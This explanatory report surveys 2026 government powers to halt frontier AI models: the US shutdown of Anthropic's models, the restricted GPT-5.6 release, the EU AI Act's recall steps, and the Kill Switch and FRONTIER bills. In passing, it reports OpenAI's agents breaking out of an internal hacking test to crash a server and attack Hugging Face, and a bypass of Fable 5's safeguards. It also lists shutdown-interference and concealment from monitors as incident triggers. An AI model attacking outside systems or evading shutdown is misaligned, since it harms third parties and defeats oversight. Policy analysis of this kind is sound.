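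On 26 June about 20 companies got access to OpenAI's GPT‑5.6, all with the government's approval (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)). OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was restricting access at the government's request and didn't think such a process should become "the long-term default". It had rated the model below Critical for hacking.

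CAISI did more testing while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a wide release, and the company announced that the model would launch on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official objected to the phrase in a statement added to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

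The shutdown of Anthropic's models probably played a part in OpenAI's decision to agree, but OpenAI had already been working with the government on the release before the shutdown.

In the same two weeks, OpenAI's agents crashed one of its internal servers before they attacked Hugging Face. The government was reviewing who outside the company could use GPT-5.6, so its review did nothing about what was happening inside. The order to Anthropic had a similar gap, because it let the company's American staff keep using both models. The two measures could keep a hacking tool away from criminals or spies, but they would do little about a model that escaped its developer's control.

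### A finished framework that the public can't read

The voluntary framework that Trump had ordered was ready by its 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed this two days later but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The test and the threshold for covered models are classified. The framework isn't, but the White House didn't publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

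There are good reasons to classify a hacking test. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them and escape review, and an attacker might learn which flaws worried the government most. Those reasons don't apply to rules about who decides, how long the decision takes and how a company can object, so an unclassified framework could include them.

The secrecy also affects developers unequally. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers of open-source AI were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right called for publication. Leaving these developers out gives established companies a head start. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, fall outside the review, according to クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026). These models most need a check before release because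 nobody can recall them afterwards.

The NSA took a leading role in the testing. In late August its deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The framework was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists some of what outsiders didn't know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction could affect UK AISI, which tests American models before their release.

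On 3 December the heads of Trump's AI task force and leaders of AI companies agreed on deadlines for four main goals of a nonbinding accord. One goal is for the companies to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the companies will repeat the arrangement that produced nearly worthless pollution reports in Gujarat.

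### Licensing in all but name

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government now decides what standards the most powerful models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them, without a law from Congress. The think tank, a frequent critic of Trump, worries that a president could abuse this power. Officials could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election, or hold back a company's release while letting a favoured rival go ahead. It has no evidence that either has happened. It also accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that presidents may need a temporary power to restrict a model.

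The White House replies that testing is voluntary and that the executive order rules out licensing. This describes the order fairly, but officials have described the practice differently. Nolan reports that one official told Axios in June that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary route.

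Volunteering for a review can make sense even for a company that thinks another shutdown is unlikely. Suppose it expects a review to delay its launch by 13 days, as with GPT-5.6, and an order like the one Anthropic received to shut its model down for 18 days. Suppose also that a day of shutdown costs five times as much as a day of delay, because customers already depend on the model. The review is then cheaper if the company puts the chance of a shutdown above about 14%. After June 2026, many executives would probably put the chance higher than that for a model with exceptional hacking skills.

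The critics therefore seem to be right about how the system works for the few companies that make such models. It is still weaker than a real licensing system in one respect, since a company willing to take the risk can lawfully release a model without asking. It is also worse for the companies, because a licensing law would normally tell them what they had to prove.

### Fast, but with few rules

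Here is how the order of 12 June compares on the five features that specify a veto:

| Feature | What happened |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Officials' judgement, after a warning from a private company |
| Standard | None that Lutnick stated, apart from citing a rule on military intelligence |
| Burden of proof | On Anthropic, which had to satisfy officials before its models could return |
| Duration | "Until further notice", which turned out to be 18 days |
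| Override | Lutnick could change his own order, and no court ruled on it |

Officials went from Jassy's warning to a binding order in about a day, and Anthropic complied in under five hours. By comparison, the FAA took more than four months to ground the 737 MAX after its first crash. If Fable 5 really had been about to help someone attack a power grid, waiting a few days for committee meetings could have been disastrous. Kessler said an order of this kind didn't need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences.

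But speed doesn't explain why there was no standard. Many security experts think every current model is vulnerable to some kind of bypass, and Anthropic said its competitors couldn't release anything new either if one narrow bypass were enough to ban a model. A usable standard would have to set how serious a bypass must be to justify a shutdown. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have proposed scoring each bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily they could find it. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in the first, since its whole defence in June was that existing tools could do the same. Somebody other than the developers should therefore set the scores that trigger a shutdown.

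Another weakness is that the warning came from another company. Rasser argues that acting on one company's unvalidated claims about another is itself a form of capture. Amazon's researchers may have been right, and Amazon had billions of dollars at stake in Anthropic's success, but the next warning could come from a competitor with a launch planned for the following week. Officials could still issue an emergency order based on such a warning, as long as the order expired after a day or two unless independent testers confirmed the danger.

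If the order was a false alarm, it did considerable harm. Hundreds of millions of people lost access to Fable 5, and organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software were less safe because they lost it for two weeks. Foreign users had no say in the decision. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals in his country had been using Fable 5, and French politicians took the shutdown as a reason to stop depending on American AI. If other countries regard a US veto as arbitrary, they could turn to models that no US agency can switch off.

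The case shows that the government can stop a hosted frontier model within hours, using powers it already has. It is much weaker evidence about whether the government should, because nobody knows what people would have done with Fable 5 during those 18 days. It also doesn't show which faults are common to emergency stops and which came from one administration dealing with a company it disliked. A different government might have published its reasons for using the same power, and this one might have treated a friendlier company more gently.

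Anthropic lost the most from the order, but on the night of the shutdown it still said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law. It said the process used for this order had been neither transparent nor fair.

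## Laws and bills that give someone the power to block

The European Union already has a law of the kind Anthropic asked for in June, with a procedure for taking a model off the market. In the United States, members of Congress have introduced several bills of this kind, but none had become law by early December 2026. The law and the bills differ most in what has to happen before an official can act and in how soon a court can review the decision.

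### From an alert to a recall in Europe

The EU's AI Act pairs an advisory body with a veto body. The advisers are a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed for two-year terms in June 2026, according to era.gv.at's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). The Commission holds the veto and enforces the rules through its AI Office. An alert from the panel could lead to a recall in four steps:

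1. The panel sends the AI Office a "qualified alert". Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel* gives the two permitted grounds. The panel must have reason to suspect either that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the law's conditions for a model with systemic risk.
2. The Commission informs a board of member states' representatives. It may then demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model.
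3. If the evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce that risk. It can also tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. If the developer doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

Developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model, so this is an emergency stop rather than prior approval.

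The panel has to give facts and reasons for an alert, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. Under the same article, the Commission "may" investigate but doesn't have to act or publish its reasons for not acting. It can also investigate without an alert, so a timid or captured panel can't shield a developer by staying silent.

In July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during the year before the AI Office gained full investigative powers, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*. But the Commission appointed the panel's members only on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, so there was nobody to send alerts for ten of those twelve months.

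### Europe's first requests

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, says the requests went to more than 30 companies on 1 September. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, so it had roughly one person for each company.

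The AI Office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organisations, including Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the companies had already volunteered documents but the AI Office judged them insufficient. The AI Office can fine a company that withholds what it asks for, whereas METR had to accept the limits OpenAI set on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

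Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that OpenAI's agents were taking an internal test and ran mostly on an unreleased model, while the Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the EU market.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December there was no public sign that it had done any of this, or that the panel had sent an alert. The threat may have made companies more forthcoming, but outsiders can't easily check.

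### A kill switch that needs an incident

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. The bill would require large developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. It would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

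The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability. The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could stop the order. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day.

The Secretary could act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. Four kinds of incident count:

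- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to both the Hugging Face attack and the problems behind the June shutdown, but the bill doesn't fit either case very well. In June, researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but nobody had shown that the model had killed anyone, done $100 million of damage or escaped control, so the Secretary probably could not yet have acted under the bill.

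The Hugging Face attack began in a hacking test, so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the exception for structured testing covers it. The government could reply that the attack stopped being a test once the agents broke out. Congress should settle this in the text, because a developer's own tests are a likely place for a dangerous model to cause trouble first.

In other cases the trigger is very broad. An AI office assistant that deleted a customer's files to finish a task sooner could count as pursuing an unintended goal. The response has to be proportionate, which would probably rule out a shutdown over deleted files, but the Secretary would decide what is proportionate.

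A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days. The order would not expire, so the model would stay off if neither the Secretary nor the court acted.

### Verifiers whom the developer hires

The other main House bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It is a stand-alone version of part of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license private organisations to verify developers' safety work. Any developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least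 $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire one of these organisations.

These verifiers would have much more power than today's voluntary testers. They would have a legal right to unredacted records, staff and systems, including those for models that a company uses only internally. At least every six months, a verifier would send its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so managers couldn't soften it first, as Thiokol's managers did before the *Challenger* launch. The company would have 14 days to describe what it would do about the recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was enough. Fines for breaking these rules could reach $1 million a day. The American nuclear safety board lacks this combination of a duty to respond, a deadline and a penalty.

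The main weakness is that each developer would choose its own verifier, the arrangement that produced nearly worthless audits in Gujarat. The bill has some protections against this:

- The Under Secretary would have to write rules on conflicts of interest.
- The Under Secretary could order a new assessment to check an earlier one, much as the engineering colleges rechecked pollution readings.
- A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

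The threat of losing a licence may be a weak deterrent, because catastrophes are rare and a lenient verifier could collect fees for years before anything went wrong. Verifiers would also be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes another reason to be careful.

### What "imminent catastrophic risk" permits

A verifier couldn't block anything itself. If it determined that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue an emergency order, but wouldn't be required to issue one or even to answer the referral.

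The Secretary could also act without a referral. An order could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use, so it could halt a training run. The Kill Switch Act doesn't clearly allow that. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on the model's outputs.

How easily the Secretary could use this power depends on what counts as an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and it defines catastrophic risk roughly as California's law does. Read literally, the definition requires only the risk to be present, so the catastrophe could be years away. A Secretary might therefore apply the term to almost any very capable model that somebody could steal. Courts might read "imminent" more narrowly, but Congress could remove the doubt by specifying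 how soon the harm must be likely to occur.

The definition excludes risks from information that people can already get from sources other than general-purpose AI models. Anthropic's main argument in June, that weaker models could find the same software flaws, wouldn't qualify for that exclusion.

An emergency order would begin as a provisional order and could then become final:

| | Provisional order | Final order |
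|---|---|---|
| What the Secretary needs | A preliminary determination | A written finding with facts and reasons |
| How long it lasts | Up to 45 days | 90 days, renewable with a new finding each time |
| Who receives it | The developer, and Congress within three days | The public as well, with redactions |
| Who reviews it | The Commerce Department, at a hearing | A federal court in Washington |

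The controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order could last that long without the public seeing it. No court could review it in that time unless the developer claimed that the law, or the Secretary's authority under it, was unconstitutional.

Anthropic would still have had much better protection than it did in June. Before issuing an order, the Secretary would normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem. In the order, the Secretary would have to explain where the danger came from, what would end the restriction and whether a repair could help. At a hearing, the department would have to hand over the information it had relied on and show that adequate evidence supported the order.

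The Secretary could easily avoid some of the limits. Before issuing a final order, the Secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment using the department's published methods, but only if the department had published any. This would give a Secretary who wanted fewer constraints a reason not to publish them. The Secretary would also appoint the Under Secretary and could overrule that official's advice.

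Another clause would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It wouldn't cover restrictions on other grounds, such as the rule about foreign military intelligence that Lutnick cited in June, and a future Secretary could try the same approach.

The FRONTIER Act sets a fine of up to $10 million a day for disobeying an order, half the maximum under the Kill Switch Act. A company with $60 billion in annual revenue takes in about $164 million a day, so either fine could cost it less than switching off its main product. But the FRONTIER Act also allows up to ten years in prison for people who wilfully disobey an order, which would probably deter executives more than a fine.

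### Laws that mostly require information

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closer to requiring prior approval. Developers of the largest models would have to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deploying them, or pay at least $1 million a day. They wouldn't have to pass the tests, so the bill wouldn't yet give the department a veto. The department would use the results to help Congress design permanent rules.

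According to Mills, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department on 24 September 2026, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

The state laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. These disclosures can embarrass a careless company, and state officials can seek fines, but neither law creates a body that approves models.

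The FRONTIER Act would bar states from enforcing new obligations on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. It would replace them with federal versions, some of them stronger, but the country would depend more on one official, the Commerce Secretary. If the Secretary ignored a warning, states would have fewer ways to respond.

China comes closer to requiring prior approval for public services. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register before launch. The tests focus on the content a service produces for users, including political content. The procedure offers little protection against a dangerous model that a company uses only internally, and a government could use it to suppress criticism.

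### What would make a veto legitimate

A statute can set out who may act, but officials can still abuse the power it gives them. Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security review agency that would follow the same process for every developer. The agency would have its own emergency powers, safeguards against capture, proper funding and a path towards mutual recognition with allied countries. Mutual recognition could help with one of the problems seen in June, when foreign hospitals and companies lost access to a model because of a decision their governments had no part in.

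Rasser expects critics to object that industry would capture such an agency or politicians would misuse it. He replies that the present system is already vulnerable to both, as the events of June showed. This is a good argument against the present system, but it doesn't show that a permanent agency would do better. Companies would have a lasting reason to influence the agency, so its safeguards would matter more than its existence.

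The Center for American Progress wants any power to restrict a model to come with mandatory disclosure, access to courts and perhaps a congressional override. These safeguards would apply whatever legal authority the government used, which would close the gap in the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause. The FRONTIER Act provides disclosure and access to courts only once an order is final. The Kill Switch Act allows an immediate court challenge, but it requires a report to Congress rather than to the public. Neither bill has a congressional override.

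A congressional override would be hard to design. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a law and presenting it to the president. A president who supported a shutdown could veto that law, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override the veto. An expiry date avoids this problem, because the president would need Congress to pass a law to extend an order beyond, say, 90 days. The FRONTIER Act instead lets the Secretary renew an order indefinitely.

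Members of the new Congress want to regulate AI, but their bills would have to survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Sponsors of this year's bills will have to reintroduce any that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January.

In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono warns that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and could endanger constitutionally protected expression. The Center for American Progress, which usually disagrees with Cato, similarly worries that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's political answers in return for allowing its release.

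The FRONTIER Act makes this kind of abuse harder by tying orders to mass deaths or enormous damage. But a company that thought a provisional order was meant to punish it for its model's opinions might have to wait until the order became final to challenge it in court. The bill allows earlier challenges to the law itself and to the Secretary's authority, but doesn't clearly allow them over the motive for a particular order. Congress could add an exception for free speech claims and forbid any condition about a model's political views.

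Published standards would help with both capture and censorship. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that hacking is the easiest place to start, since a model either exploits a software flaw or it doesn't. It proposes making the government's hacking test the basis of compulsory review, because developers can opt out of a voluntary system. Officials could keep the test questions classified and still publish the score that triggers a review.

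### A power to block can stop working

Even a well-written law may be useless if officials can no longer carry out an order. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, whether or not they want to use that ability today.

His argument is based on the difference between the hardware needed to train a model and the hardware needed to run it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, but a cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. The weights of the largest downloadable models total around a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government that wants to stop a model from being trained therefore has to watch a limited number of large data centres, but once the model exists, it may have to watch every small cluster that could run a copy. Deleting the model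 wouldn't fully solve this, because a government could struggle to prove to its rivals that no copies were left.

Barnett lists 15 ways to lose control and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse. These five include the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model, and progress in training methods. He cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 50,000 chips to train today, a ten-thousandfold improvement would cut that to five. This would take a little over eight years at the slowest rate and just over two at the fastest. Because nobody can predict with much confidence when control would be lost, Barnett recommends acting conservatively.

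The FRONTIER Act's emergency power covers only models trained with more than about 10^26 operations, and the Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. Like the fixed limit in MIRI's draft treaty, the threshold would become weaker as training methods improved, because developers could eventually train dangerous models that fall below it and outside the emergency power. Letting the Under Secretary lower the threshold too would fix this.

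The argument also counts against requiring an incident first, as the Kill Switch Act does. By the time a model has killed ten people, someone may have copied it, and neither the Act nor a European recall would reach those copies.

Barnett's case is weaker for dangers that need a lot of computing power after training. A few chips can run a model, but a criminal might need thousands to run a large team of agents at once. Barnett accepts that if dangerous uses require that much hardware, they may be possible only in large data centres that governments could already monitor. Orders to the companies running those centres would then still be useful after a leak.

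MIRI wants to halt the race to superintelligence, but someone who opposes a halt could still accept much of this argument. It supports creating a blocking power early, but doesn't imply that any current model should be blocked. Keeping the option open has drawbacks, since the full system Barnett describes includes monitored data centres, international inspections and limits on AI research. He thinks these drawbacks would be relatively small for now, but the events of June showed that officials may use a blocking power as soon as they have one.

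### Powers, triggers and overrides

| Law or bill | Who can block, and what | Trigger | Who can reverse it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | Serious concern about a systemic risk, with or without a panel alert | The Commission or the EU's courts | In force; information requests sent |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security Secretary can limit or shut down a model in use | A covered incident that has already occurred | The Secretary or a federal appeals court | Introduced in the House |
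| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary can suspend development, release or internal use | Imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary; a federal court once the order is final | Introduced in the House |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Nobody can block a model for failing; developers must join the testing programme before deployment | Failure to take part | The courts | Introduced in the Senate |
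| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No approval body | None; missing disclosures can lead to fines | No block to reverse | Signed into law |
| China's registration rules | Regulators can keep a public service from launching | No completed assessment and registration | Higher government authorities | In force |
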